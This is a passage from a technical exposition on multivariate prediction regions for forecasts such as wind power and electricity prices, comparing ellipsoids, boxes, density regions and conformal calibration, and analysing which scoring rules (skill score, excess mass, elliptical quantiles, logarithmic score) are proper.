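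The range an ellipsoid spans along one axis is too wide to serve as a prediction interval for that outcome at the same level. In the running example, the 90% ellipse extends from −2.146 to 2.146 along each axis at either correlation, and an interval of that width covers its outcome 96.8% of the time. The gap grows quickly with the number of outcomes. A 95% ellipsoid for 24 outcomes extends 6.03 standard deviations in each direction, and a Gaussian outcome lies further out only about twice in a billion cases. The Bonferroni box at the same level extends only 3.08 standard deviations. The ellipsoid has a smaller volume, but it includes points where one outcome is extreme as long as the others are close to their means.

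### Covariance estimates from too few members

The chi-square scale assumes that the covariance matrix is known. A small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of it, and the inverse in $D^2$ magnifies the errors. Suppose that 50 members and the observation all come from the same Gaussian distribution of 24 outcomes, so that the ensemble is perfect. For one new observation, the exact distribution of $D^2$ is then

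$$D^2\sim\frac{d\,(m^2-1)}{m\,(m-d)}\,F_{d,\,m-d},$$

where $m$ is the number of members and $F$ is the F distribution, the usual one for ratios of estimated variances. The correct 95% limit is about 90, but the chi-square limit is 36.4. An ellipsoid with the chi-square limit, nominally at 95%, would contain the observation only 28% of the time.

With 24 members or fewer, the estimated matrix has no inverse at all, because the members do not vary in every direction. Xu, Jiang and Xie (2024), in *Conformal prediction for multi-dimensional time series by ellipsoidal sets*, deal with this by dropping directions in which the estimated variance is below a small threshold. Errors in those directions then no longer count towards the distance, so strictly speaking the region has no limit there. Another remedy is to blend the unstable estimate with a more stable one. Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau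 (2022), in *Ellipsoidal conformal inference for Multi-Target Regression*, estimate a local covariance matrix from the errors in the most similar past cases and average it with the matrix from all cases:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{blend}}=\lambda\,\hat\Sigma_{\text{local}}+(1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma_{\text{all}}.$$

A forecaster with a small ensemble can do the same, using the covariance of past forecast errors as the stable part. Replacing the chi-square limit with an empirical quantile corrects the ellipsoid's coverage but not its shape, so a poorly estimated ellipsoid will still be larger than necessary.

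### Highest density regions

The highest density region contains all points where the forecast density $f$ is at least some threshold $t$, chosen so that the region has probability 90%. It is the smallest region with that probability, because any other region would replace some of these points with points of lower density and so need more volume to reach 90%.

If the density is known, the forecaster can find the threshold by drawing many points from the forecast, computing the density at each, and taking the 10% quantile of these values. The region contains every point whose density is at least this threshold. For a Gaussian forecast, the density falls as the Mahalanobis distance rises, so the highest density region is the ellipsoid. The ellipse areas of 14.47 and 8.68 in the running example are therefore the smallest possible for 90% coverage.

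The ellipse and the highest density region differ when the forecast has several peaks. Suppose two weather patterns are equally likely, and the two quantities are independent and normal with unit variance, centred at (−4, 0) under one pattern and (4, 0) under the other. The 90% highest density region consists of two separate discs with a total area of 28.9. An ellipse with the overall mean and covariance needs an area of about 49 for the same coverage, and its centre lies between the discs, where outcomes hardly ever occur.

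An ensemble has no density, so the forecaster must estimate one, for example by placing a small Gaussian bump on each member and adding the bumps up. With many outcomes, this requires a very large ensemble. It is simpler to draw a ball of the same radius around every member and use the union of the balls as the region. Dheur, Fontana and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* that this union is also a density region, for a density that depends only on the distance to the nearest member. The region can follow several peaks, but the balls must grow as the number of outcomes rises, because the members lie further apart.

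### Conformal calibration

All of these regions inherit the errors of the forecast. If it is overconfident, its 90% regions will contain fewer than 90% of observations. Conformal calibration corrects this using past cases, without assuming that the forecast distribution is right. The common "split" version works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ past cases that played no part in fitting the forecasting model.
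2. Choose a number that measures how badly an observation fits its forecast, such as $D^2$ for an ellipsoid, the largest standardised deviation for a band, or the distance to the nearest member for a set of balls. The literature calls this a nonconformity score, though it is not a scoring rule for forecasts.
3. Compute it for all $n$ cases and sort the results from lowest to highest.
4. Take the value at position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
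5. For the new forecast, issue the region of all points whose nonconformity score is at most that value.

With 100 past cases and a 90% level, $k$ is 91. The guarantee requires that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new observation's nonconformity score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101, and it is among the lowest 91 with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. In general the coverage is $k/(n+1)$, which is never below $1-\alpha$.

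This is an average over possible sets of past cases as well as over new ones. Once a forecaster has chosen a set of 100 cases, the true coverage is fixed and may differ from 90%. Dheur and colleagues show that, across possible sets, the true coverage follows a beta distribution, which in this example has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With the 2,048 calibration cases in their experiments, the standard deviation would be 0.7 points.

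More importantly, the guarantee does not apply to each kind of situation separately. Suppose one day in four is stormy, with errors three times as large as on calm days, and a forecaster uses the same circular region every day for two independent outcomes. Conformal calibration will find a radius that covers 90% of outcomes overall, but almost 100% on calm days and only 60% on stormy ones, when the forecast matters most. Dheur and colleagues cite a proof that no method can generally guarantee the right coverage in every situation without further assumptions. A forecaster can still come closer by making the region depend on the day's forecast.

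One way to build density regions is to apply the same density threshold to every forecast. Another is to give every region the same forecast probability, so the threshold is lower when the forecast is more spread out. With the second method, conformal calibration corrects only that probability. For example, if 90% of past observations fell inside the forecaster's nominal 95% regions, the calibrated 90% region for a new forecast is its nominal 95% region.

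Exchangeability is also doubtful for time series, where errors change with the seasons and large errors often follow one another. Xu and colleagues therefore predict the quantile of the next Mahalanobis distance from recent distances and update this prediction at every step. They bound how far the coverage can be from its target when the errors are stationary (their distribution stays the same over time) and the dependence between them fades as they get further apart in time. The bound shrinks as the sample grows and the point forecasts improve.

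### How much smaller are ellipsoids than boxes?

Xu and colleagues compared ellipsoids with boxes on simulated time series, using 80,000 time steps for training and 20,000 for testing. Both methods reached the 90% coverage target, and the boxes covered up to 93% when the outcomes were correlated. The table shows the average size of the boxes divided by the average size of the ellipsoids.

| Number of outcomes | Independent outcomes | Correlated outcomes |
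|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 129 |
| 20 | 95 | 6.5 million |

Such ratios overstate the difference, because volume multiplies small differences across all dimensions. A ratio of 95 in 20 dimensions means the box is about 26% larger per dimension. For the correlated series the figure is 119%, but there the simulation favoured ellipsoids, because the errors were Gaussian and their covariance matrices came from multiplying random matrices by their own transpose, which often produces strong correlations.

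Xu and colleagues also used real measurements from wind farms, solar sensors and traffic sensors, with a target coverage of 95%. For wind speeds at eight sites, their ellipsoids had an average volume of 72, against 253 for the smaller of two box methods. But the local ellipsoids of Messoudi and colleagues had a volume of 1,090 on the same data, so an ellipsoidal shape alone doesn't explain the advantage. Xu and colleagues also updated the scale of their ellipsoids at every step, while the local method did not. The wind data had only 764 observations in total, which may have been too few to estimate local covariances.

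In Messoudi and colleagues' own experiments, the benefit came from adapting the ellipse to each case. On simulated pairs of outcomes whose covariance varied with the inputs, an ellipse with one fixed covariance matrix had an average area of 1.84 at the 90% level, compared with about 1.75 for the boxes and 1.39 for the adapted, or local, ellipse. On 19 real datasets, the local ellipsoid had the smallest average volume 15 times. Its coverage was also closer to the target than that of the boxes on most of the smaller datasets, where box coverage fell as low as 63%. On one of the four datasets where the local ellipsoid lost, the only smaller region was a box that covered too few observations (69%) for its size to count as an advantage.

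Henderson, Mazoyer and Gamboa show in *Adaptive inference with random ellipsoids through Conformal Conditional Linear Expectation* that their conformal ellipsoids have a smaller volume than ordinary balls when the distribution is elliptical, meaning that its density contours are ellipsoids. The distribution of real forecast errors often has another shape, and then even a box can be smaller than an ellipsoid.

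In *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) compared boxes from quantile regression with two kinds of ellipsoid, one with a single covariance matrix and one with local matrices, on nine real datasets. The box was smaller than both ellipsoids on three datasets at the 90% level and on six at the 99% level. This is probably because an ellipsoid scales in all directions at once. If one outcome has a long tail on one side, reaching 99% coverage means extending the region on the other side and in the other outcomes too.

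### Density regions in the nine-method comparison

Dheur and colleagues compared nine conformal methods, including boxes, density regions and sets of balls but no plain ellipsoid. In one simulation, pairs of outcomes were scattered around a half-circle whose radius varied with the input. All nine methods covered between 80% and 82% of outcomes on average, for a target of 80%. The table shows six of them and includes coverage in the worst-covered slice of the test cases, to check how evenly each method performed.

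| Region | Median area | Coverage in the worst slice |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 8.47 | 80% |
| Density region, same threshold for all forecasts | 7.03 | 71% |
| Density region, threshold set for each forecast | 6.80 | 80% |
| Balls around members, same radius for all forecasts | 9.16 | 71% |
| Balls around members, radius set for each forecast | 9.14 | 82% |
| Image of a ball under a learned map | 8.24 | 81% |

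The last method resembles the centre-outward regions from optimal transport, because the learned map is the gradient of a convex function. The box covered the outcomes evenly but was 25% larger than the best density region. Using one threshold for all forecasts gave far too little coverage in some situations.

Results on 13 real datasets, with 2 to 16 outcomes each, were similar. The methods that adjust to each forecast had the most even coverage. Among them, the density region had the smallest median size, but its advantage over the other two was not statistically significant. Boxes were larger but by far the fastest to compute. Methods that draw samples for each forecast typically took 100 to 200 times as long.

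### Learning the shape directly

Since a small region is the goal, one can also search for it directly. The 2025 method by Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues considers regions of the form

$$\{y:\ \|M(y-\mu)\|_p\le 1\},\qquad \|z\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|z_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

and learns the centre $\mu$, the matrix $M$ and the exponent $p$ together. With $p=2$ the region is an ellipsoid, and as $p$ grows it approaches a box (tilted, if $M$ rotates the axes). The method looks for the smallest such region that contains the required share of the training data, then rescales it by conformal calibration. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard even for a fixed $p$, so it settles for a good local solution. On the nine real datasets and at both levels, 18 comparisons in all, the learned region had the smallest average volume 16 times. But these regions have a single centre and can't split into separate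 parts. The paper also warns that pursuing small volume too aggressively can reduce coverage in particular situations, because the guarantee only concerns the average.

Super-level-set regression, which Braun and colleagues proposed in 2026, removes both restrictions. Its target is again the highest density region, which is called a super-level set because it contains the points where the density exceeds a threshold, but the method does not estimate the density. It learns a function $G(x,y)$ and a limit $q(x)$, where $x$ denotes the forecast's inputs, and the region is all $y$ with $G(x,y)\le q(x)$. Training alternates between two steps. The first fits $q(x)$ as the 90% quantile of $G$ by minimizing the pinball loss. The second changes $G$ to reduce the region's volume, using only observations close to the current boundary, so the model does not have to describe the extreme tails.

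The method can also combine several components to produce regions with separate parts. On six real datasets, it achieved about the same trade-off between region size and evenness of coverage as a method that estimates the full density first. Braun and colleagues say they wanted to establish this consistency rather than run a benchmark, so the results do not show that skipping the density estimate makes regions smaller.

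### Choosing a shape

Boxes suit decisions that depend on limits for single outcomes. A grid operator who must act if the wind at any site exceeds 25 metres per second can check the interval for each site. Boxes are also the only one of these shapes that is easy to read with more than three outcomes. A box for 24 hourly prices can be drawn as a band on an ordinary chart. A 24-dimensional ellipsoid can't be shown this way, because drawing its extent along each axis would greatly exaggerate the uncertainty.

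Ellipsoids suit errors that are roughly elliptical. They are also convenient in robust optimisation, which looks for the decision with the best result under the worst outcome in a region. If the cost is a weighted sum of the outcomes with weights $a$, the worst case over an ellipsoid has a simple formula:

$$\max_{y}\,a^\top y=a^\top\mu+r\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma\,a}.$$

For the power station that serves two cities, the cost is the sum of the two demand deviations. The 90% ellipse gives a worst case of 4.07 at correlation 0.8 and 1.36 at correlation −0.8, while the Bonferroni box gives 3.92 in both cases. With negative correlation, a planner who relied on the box would pay for capacity to meet a peak in both cities at once, which hardly ever happens. (If the sum is all that matters, its own 95% quantile is a better guide than any region. At correlation 0.8 that quantile is 3.12.)

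Density regions are best for skewed or multi-peaked forecasts, provided the density estimate is good enough. Their main practical drawback is that they are hard to describe. With many outcomes, a forecaster can often do little more than test whether a given point is in the region.

Physical limits complicate all of these choices. If two wind farms each have an expected output of 10% of capacity with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 90% ellipse extends down to −11.5%. Cutting off the impossible part makes the region smaller without affecting coverage, since no observation can fall there. The forecaster can instead transform the outcomes to an unbounded scale, build the region there and convert it back. This also preserves coverage, but the smallest region on the transformed scale is generally not the smallest in the original units.

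Neither remedy works for values that occur with positive probability, such as a solar plant's output of exactly zero at night. The outcome then has no ordinary density, and if the output is always zero at that hour, its variance is zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse. It is better to leave such hours out of the region and forecast them separately.

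## Scoring a prediction region

Most studies of prediction regions report how often the regions contained the outcomes (coverage) and how large the regions were on average (average volume), leaving the reader to weigh one against the other. For a single outcome, the interval score combines size and coverage in one number. Finding a similar score for several outcomes is harder, because some obvious candidates reward the wrong regions and the smallest region with a stated coverage may have no proper score at all.

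### Coverage and average volume side by side

If a region's true coverage is $\tau$ and the $n$ cases are independent, the standard error of the observed coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}} .$$

With 100 independent cases, the share of outcomes that fall inside a 90% region has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The error is larger when misses cluster, as when one storm causes several forecasts to miss. Reducing it to 1 point takes 900 independent cases, or about two and a half years of daily forecasts.

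An error of 3 percentage points in coverage matters because it can go with a large difference in volume. For a Gaussian forecast, the 87% region is 11% smaller than the 90% region with two outcomes, and 38% smaller with 24. An overconfident forecaster can therefore appear much sharper than a calibrated one after 100 cases, while the coverage figures provide little evidence of the overconfidence.

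Even when coverage and volume are known exactly, it is often unclear which forecaster did better. If one has 88% coverage and an average volume of 10, and another has 91% and 12, the answer depends on how much extra volume a point of coverage is worth. One solution is to compare volumes at equal coverage. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (Clémençon and Thomas, 2017) does this for methods that rank observations by how abnormal they are. Each method gives every point a number, and the points above a threshold form a region. Lowering the threshold enlarges the region, and the mass-volume curve plots the region's volume against the probability it contains. One method is better than another if its curve is lower everywhere, and ranking points by the true density gives the lowest possible curve. If two curves cross, neither method is better overall. An evaluator of forecasts could similarly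 rescale each forecaster's regions until all have the same coverage. This compares the shapes of the regions fairly, but it does not penalize forecasters for stating the wrong coverage level.

Averages cause another problem when some days are harder to forecast than others, and more data does not remove it. In the earlier example with one stormy day in four, outcomes are now normal, with standard deviations of 1 on calm days and 3 on stormy ones. An honest forecaster issues a 90% disc every day, with an average area of 43.4. A second forecaster has the same information but issues 96.7% discs on calm days and 70% discs on stormy ones. Overall coverage is still 90%, and the average area is 24% smaller, at 33.0. The second forecaster therefore scores better on volume with the same coverage, even though none of its discs has the requested 90% level.

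### The ellipsoidal skill score

Golestaneh, Pinson and colleagues (2017), in *Ellipsoidal Prediction Regions for Multivariate Uncertainty Characterization*, proposed a single score for ellipsoids. They had power systems in mind, where planners use ellipsoids as inputs to robust optimisation and often choose their size by trial and error. For $n$ ellipsoids with nominal coverage $\tau$, the score is

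$$\mathrm{Sc}_\tau=\left|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\xi_t-\tau)\,V_t^{1/d}\right|,$$

where $\xi_t$ is 1 if ellipsoid $t$ contains the observation and 0 if not, $V_t$ is its volume and $d$ is the number of outcomes. The $d$-th root turns the volume into a typical width, which keeps the numbers manageable in high dimensions. The scores for several levels can be added up.

Golestaneh and colleagues first tested the score on simulated data. They drew 10,000 observations from a 24-dimensional Gaussian distribution in which the correlation between two outcomes faded with their distance in time. They then compared the true ellipsoids with four kinds of wrong ones:

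- ellipsoids with a wrong centre, shifted at random by up to one standard deviation in each dimension
- ellipsoids with wrong variances, most of them too large
- ellipsoids with a wrong correlation pattern
- ellipsoids with a wrong scale, between 0.01 and 3 times the correct squared radius.

The true ellipsoids had the best score at all 19 levels from 5% to 95%.

The real data were hourly electricity prices, wind power and solar power from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014. Golestaneh and colleagues centred their ellipsoids on point forecasts, updated the covariance matrix of the forecast errors over time, and tuned the squared radius for each level on past data. They compared these with Gaussian ellipsoids that used the chi-square radius. The table shows the scores on later data, summed over the levels.

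| Data | Hours forecast jointly | Tuned ellipsoids | Gaussian ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 2 | 0.119 | 0.914 |
| Price | 24 | 0.069 | 0.794 |
| Wind | 2 | 1.023 | 1.483 |
| Wind | 24 | 2.119 | 4.223 |
| Solar | 2 | 0.570 | 1.745 |
| Solar | 11 | 0.562 | 2.411 |

The coverage of the Gaussian ellipsoids differed from the nominal level by up to 47 percentage points. They covered too many observations at low levels and too few at high ones. One would expect this if most days have small errors and a few have very large ones. With 24 hours, the tuned squared radius reached about 70, compared with 36.4 for a 95% Gaussian ellipsoid. With the same covariance matrix, the tuned ellipsoid would be 39% wider in every direction.

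### What the skill score leaves out

Golestaneh and colleagues did not ask whether their score is proper. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that it isn't. If all the ellipsoids have the same volume $V$, the score reduces to

$$\mathrm{Sc}_\tau=V^{1/d}\times\left|\text{observed coverage}-\tau\right| .$$

Volume enters the score only as a multiplier of the coverage error, so it has no effect when that error is zero. At a nominal level of 90%, with size measured as $V^{1/d}$, a forecaster with 88 hits in 100 and regions of size 3 scores $0.02\times3=0.06$. Another with 90 hits in 100 and regions of size 30 scores 0, the best possible result, even though its regions are ten times as wide.

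The score also fails for very small regions. If a forecaster always reports a single point, the region has zero volume, so the score is 0 even if every region misses. A forecaster who reports the true 90% region, with volume 3, has a worse expected score of about 0.07 over 100 cases, because the number of hits varies by chance.

If volumes vary from day to day, the score is a calibration check weighted by volume. It measures whether hits and misses balance when large regions count for more. This did not show up in the simulation because the four kinds of error generally change the coverage too. A harder test would have included ellipsoids with the wrong shape and a radius adjusted to restore exact coverage.

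The results on real data also support a narrower conclusion. Golestaneh and colleagues tuned their ellipsoids by minimising the same score on the training data, which gave these ellipsoids an advantage over the Gaussian ones. The coverage errors are good evidence that the chi-square radius was badly wrong for these data. But the scores do not show that the tuned ellipsoids were sharper, and for wind and solar power the tuned 95% ellipses were larger than the Gaussian ones.

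### Adding a fixed penalty for a miss

The interval score adds its penalty to the width instead of multiplying the two. The simplest extension to a region $R$ in several dimensions charges for the volume and adds a fixed amount $k$ for a miss:

$$S(R,y)=V(R)+k\,\mathbf 1\{y\notin R\}.$$

This score is proper, but not for a region with fixed coverage. If the outcome has density $f$, the expected score is

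$$V(R)+k\,\big(1-P(R)\big)=k+\int_R\big(1-k f(y)\big)\,dy .$$

Including a point lowers the expected score if $kf(y)$ is greater than 1 and raises it otherwise. The best region therefore contains the points where the density exceeds $1/k$, whatever its coverage. Statisticians call an equivalent form of this score the excess mass score.

No single penalty $k$ makes the 90% region the best report on both calm and stormy days. In the running example at correlation 0, the density at the edge of the 90% region is 0.0159, so a penalty of $k=62.8$ makes that region the best report. With the same penalty at correlation 0.8, the best region covers 94%. If the correlation is 0 but both standard deviations triple, the best region covers only 10%. If they quadruple, the density is below 0.0159 everywhere, so the best report is an empty region.

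The interval score avoids this because its penalty grows with the distance between the outcome and the interval. When all errors triple, so do the widths and the penalties. Brehmer and Gneiting showed that essentially every proper score for the central interval is a sum of scores for its two endpoints. They also showed that, among such scores that are smooth in the endpoints, only the interval score treats both ends alike and responds to a change of scale in this way, apart from rescaling and terms that do not depend on the forecast.

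A fixed penalty makes sense when the actual costs have this form. A team searching the sea for a lost container pays about the same for each square kilometre and loses a fixed amount if the container lies outside the search area. The team should search wherever the probability density is high enough to justify the cost.

Meng, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Scoring Functions for Multivariate Distributions and Level Sets*, derived the excess mass score from a score for the whole density. If we write it as $tV(R)-\mathbf 1\{y\in R\}$, with density threshold $t=1/k$, and add it up over all thresholds, we get half the quadratic score,

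$$\int f(z)^2\,dz-2f(y).$$

Similarly, pinball losses at all levels add up to the CRPS. The same method gives a score for the set of points where the joint distribution function is at least some value. This score reduces to the pinball loss when there is one outcome, but the set still has no fixed probability when there are several.

An evaluator can also fix the volume and ask for the region with the highest probability. The score is then 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that this is essentially the only proper score for intervals of fixed length. If every forecaster must submit regions of area 10, for example, the evaluator can rank the forecasters by counting their misses. Fixing the density or the volume gives a simple score, but most users want to fix the coverage.

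### Why fixed coverage is hard to elicit

Suppose an evaluator asks for any interval with exactly 90% coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting show that no score can have all such intervals, and no others, as its best reports. Suppose interval $I$ covers exactly 90% under two distributions, $F_0$ and $F_1$, while interval $J$ covers more than 90% under $F_0$ and less under $F_1$. $I$ is a correct report under both distributions and $J$ is not, so $I$ must have the lower expected score under both. It then has the lower expected score under every mixture of the two, because the expected score under a mixture is a weighted average. But one of the mixtures gives $J$ exactly 90% coverage. Under that mixture $J$ is also correct and should tie with $I$, which is a contradiction. The same argument works when $I$ and $J$ are regions in several dimensions.

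The evaluator therefore has to specify which of the regions with 90% coverage they want. For one outcome, asking for the central interval works. But in *Forecast evaluation of quantiles, prediction intervals, and other set-valued functionals*, Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2021) proved that, under mild conditions, no score with a smooth expected value elicits the interval centred on the mean and just wide enough to cover 90%. Ellipsoids may have the same problem, because they are usually centred on the forecast mean.

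The shortest interval fails as well. Fissler and colleagues prove this with only three uniform blocks of probability, shown here for a 90% level. Under $F_0$, 90% of the probability lies evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% lies evenly between 3 and 3.22. The shortest 90% interval is $[0,1]$. Under $F_1$, the 90% lies evenly between 0 and 2 and the rest is unchanged, so the shortest interval is $[0,2]$. Let $F_\lambda$ be the mixture that gives weight $\lambda$ to $F_1$ and $1-\lambda$ to $F_0$. As soon as $\lambda$ is above zero, some probability lies between 1 and 2, and $[0,1]$ covers less than 90%. The shortest interval then jumps to $[0,2]$, because any 90% interval that reached past 3 would be longer.

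Suppose a strictly proper score $S$ existed, and let $\Delta(\lambda)$ be the expected score of $[0,1]$ minus that of $[0,2]$ under $F_\lambda$. Then

$$\Delta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\Delta(0)+\lambda\,\Delta(1),$$

which is a straight line. At $\lambda=0$ it must be negative, because $[0,1]$ is the best report. At every $\lambda$ above 0 it must be positive, because $[0,2]$ is. No straight line can jump from negative to positive in this way, so the score cannot exist.

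The result holds for any class of distributions that contains all those with bounded densities, even if the score can be infinite. For counts, Brehmer and Gneiting proved it for any class that contains all single-peaked distributions with a given peak at 1 or higher. They also have a more flexible version for continuous outcomes, but it still requires a gap next to the shortest interval, and no outcome can fall in that gap. It is not known whether the result holds for densities that are positive everywhere, including mixtures of Gaussian distributions, but Fissler and colleagues conjecture that it does. If every distribution in the class has a symmetric density with a single peak, the interval score elicits the shortest interval, because the shortest interval is then the central one.

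Fissler and colleagues also consider regions of minimum volume, using an example with two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, that have probabilities $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. The smallest region with at least 90% coverage contains only 0 if $\lambda$ is at most 0.1, and both points if $\lambda$ is larger. The difference between the expected scores of these two reports would again have to jump as it changes sign at $\lambda = 0.1$, so no score with finite expected values elicits the smallest region on a class that includes these distributions.

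That example is less relevant to wind speeds or prices, which usually have a density. (Any finite set of points has zero volume, so "smallest" in the example must mean that the region contains no unnecessary points.) The proof for intervals does not carry over to general regions either. A region that may consist of separate parts can skip the gap and add a small piece of the block beyond 3, so it grows gradually with $\lambda$ and never jumps. According to Clémençon and Thomas, the smallest region is unique and has exactly the required probability if the density is bounded and has no flat parts. The target is therefore well defined for most continuous forecasts. It seems to be unsettled whether a proper score for it exists in that setting. The known results suggest that none does, but they do not prove it.

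### Elliptical quantiles

Another approach is to start from a score that works and accept the region it elicits. Hlubinka and Šiman (2014), in *On generalized elliptical quantiles in the nonlinear quantile regression setup*, did this for ellipsoids by using the pinball loss. They describe an ellipsoid by its centre $s$, a matrix $A$ for its shape and a number $c$ for its size. It contains the points where

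$$Q(y)=(y-s)^\top A\,(y-s)\le c,\qquad \det A=1 .$$

The elliptical quantile at level $\tau$ is the ellipsoid that minimizes the expected value of

$$S(s,A,c;y)=\begin{cases}(1-\tau)\,\big(c-Q(y)\big) & \text{if } Q(y)\le c,\\[2pt] \tau\,\big(Q(y)-c\big) & \text{if } Q(y)>c .\end{cases}$$

This is the pinball loss for the quantile $c$ of the single quantity $Q(y)$. The condition $\det A=1$ makes the ellipsoid's volume depend only on $c$, in proportion to $c^{d/2}$. Without it, a forecaster could bring the loss towards zero by shrinking $A$ and $c$ by the same factor, which leaves the ellipsoid unchanged.

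Hlubinka and Šiman use the loss to fit ellipsoids to data, but it can equally score ellipsoids that forecasters report. A forecaster who has a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a squared radius $r^2$ only needs to rescale them:

$$A=(\det\Sigma)^{1/d}\,\Sigma^{-1},\qquad c=(\det\Sigma)^{1/d}\,r^2 .$$

The score is then $(\det\Sigma)^{1/d}$ times the pinball loss of $r^2$ as a quantile of the squared Mahalanobis distance. The determinant factor penalizes a needlessly wide ellipsoid. A change of units multiplies all scores by the same number, so it does not affect how forecasts rank.

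Exact coverage follows from the choice of $c$, by the same balance that makes the pinball loss elicit a quantile. The derivative of the expected score with respect to $c$ is

$$(1-\tau)\,P(Q\le c)-\tau\,P(Q>c)=P(Q\le c)-\tau ,$$

which is zero only if the ellipsoid contains the outcome with probability $\tau$. This is true for any fixed centre and shape, so it is also true at the overall minimum.

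In the running example at correlation 0.8, $\det\Sigma$ is 0.36, so the factor is 0.6 and the 90% ellipse has $c=0.6\times4.605=2.763$. At the outcome (1, 1), $Q$ is 0.667 and the score is $0.1\times(2.763-0.667)=0.21$. At (1, −1), $Q$ is 6 and the score is $0.9\times(6-2.763)=2.91$. A forecaster who ignores the correlation reports a circle with $c=4.605$, for which $Q$ is 2 and the score is 0.26 at both points. The circle does much better at (1, −1), but such outcomes are rare at this correlation, and the ellipse has the better average score, 0.28 compared with 0.62.

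The next table compares the expected scores of several regions when the true correlation is 0.8 and the requested level is 90%.

| Region | Coverage | Area | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 90% ellipse | 90% | 8.7 | 0.28 |
| Circle widened to exact coverage | 90% | 16.0 | 0.61 |
| 99% ellipse | 99% | 17.4 | 0.44 |
| 50% ellipse | 50% | 2.6 | 0.56 |

The ellipsoidal skill score cannot distinguish the circle in the second row from the correct region, since both have exact coverage and constant volume, but the circle's pinball score is more than double the correct region's. The pinball score also reverses the result for calm and stormy days. The honest forecaster, who issued 90% discs every day, has an expected score of 1.38, and the one who issued 96.7% and 70% discs has 1.85. Each day's region has to be the best one for that day, so a forecaster gains nothing by moving coverage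 from difficult days to easy ones.

### When the elliptical quantile is not the smallest ellipsoid

If the true distribution is elliptical, as a Gaussian is, the elliptical quantile is the familiar ellipsoid around the mean and also the smallest region with its coverage. For other distributions it can be a good deal larger. When coverage is exact, the expected score equals

$$\tau(1-\tau)\,\Big(\mathbb E\big[Q\mid\text{outside}\big]-\mathbb E\big[Q\mid\text{inside}\big]\Big).$$

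The best ellipsoid minimizes this difference rather than its volume. The outcomes inside it must therefore have the same mean as those outside. A long tail on one side shifts the ellipsoid towards it until the two means are equal.

With one outcome, the ellipsoid is an interval. For an exponentially distributed waiting time with mean 1, the shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.30, the central interval from 0.05 to 3.00, and the elliptical quantile from 0.08 to 3.93. The elliptical quantile is therefore 67% longer than the shortest interval. A forecaster who reported the shortest interval would expect a score of 0.46, against 0.30 for the elliptical quantile. This is not a flaw in the score, but an evaluator who uses it has to tell forecasters which region it elicits.

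The optimum may also not be unique. Hlubinka and Šiman state that there is exactly one elliptical quantile at each level if the possible outcomes form a connected set. If there is a gap just outside the ellipsoid where no outcome can fall, increasing $c$ within that gap does not change the coverage. The derivative stays at zero, so all these ellipsoids have the same expected score.

Because $Q$ is a squared distance, the expected score is finite only if the outcomes have finite variances, and a few extreme outcomes can dominate an average score. Hlubinka and Šiman therefore consider replacing $Q$ with an increasing function of it. The square root requires only finite means, and a bounded function requires neither finite means nor finite variances. An optimal ellipsoid still has exact coverage, but quite different ellipsoids may then tie for the lowest expected score, and a numerical search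 can stop at one that is not optimal. They advise using the score with $Q$ itself as a benchmark.

In a later extension, Hlubinka and Šiman let the centre, shape and size depend on predictors. They recommend the method for fewer than ten outcomes and for error distributions that are at least symmetric about a centre. This advice concerns fitting, which becomes difficult when the shape matrix has many entries. Scoring a reported ellipsoid takes one evaluation of $Q$, even for 24 hourly prices.

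The argument for exact coverage doesn't depend on the ellipsoidal shape. One can replace $Q$ with the largest of the outcomes' deviations from the centre, each divided by a reported width, and require the product of the widths to be 1. Minimizing the same pinball loss then gives a box with exact joint coverage. For Gaussian forecasts, the mean and covariance matrix determine the ellipsoid at every level, so an evaluator can score those two instead of the region.

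## Scoring the whole joint distribution: logarithmic, Dawid–Sebastiani and energy scores

A score for a prediction region tests the forecast at one probability level and for one shape of region. Scores for the whole distribution don't require the evaluator to choose a level or a shape. The form of the forecast mainly determines which of these scores the evaluator can use. The logarithmic score requires a density, the Dawid–Sebastiani score requires only a mean and a covariance matrix, and the energy score can be computed directly from an ensemble.

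### With a density: the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(f,y)=-\log f(y).$$

It is strictly proper. If the true density is $g$, a forecaster who reports $f$ expects to score worse than one who reports $g$ by

$$\int g(y)\,\log\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}\,dy ,$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because $\log x\le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$, this integral is never negative, and it is zero only if $f$ and $g$ agree.

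A joint density is the density of the first outcome times the density of the second given the first, so the joint logarithmic score is the sum of two univariate logarithmic scores. In the running example with correlation 0.8, suppose the outcome is (2, −2). The first value is two standard deviations from its mean and scores 2.92. Given that value, the forecast for $Y_2$ has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6, so the observed −2 is six standard deviations too low and scores 18.41. The total is 21.33. The forecast with correlation −0.8 scores only 3.55. A change of units adds the same constant to every forecaster's score, so the differences between scores stay the same.

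The logarithmic score does not depend on how a forecast distributes probability among outcomes that didn't happen. If two forecasts give the same density to the place where a storm makes landfall, they get the same score, even if one puts most of the remaining probability on neighbouring places and the other puts it on a distant coast. The statistician José Bernardo considered this a virtue because he thought only the probability given to what happened should count. He proved that, under regularity conditions, every proper score with this property is essentially the logarithmic one. Gneiting and Raftery call the principle debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that also reward probability placed close to what happened.

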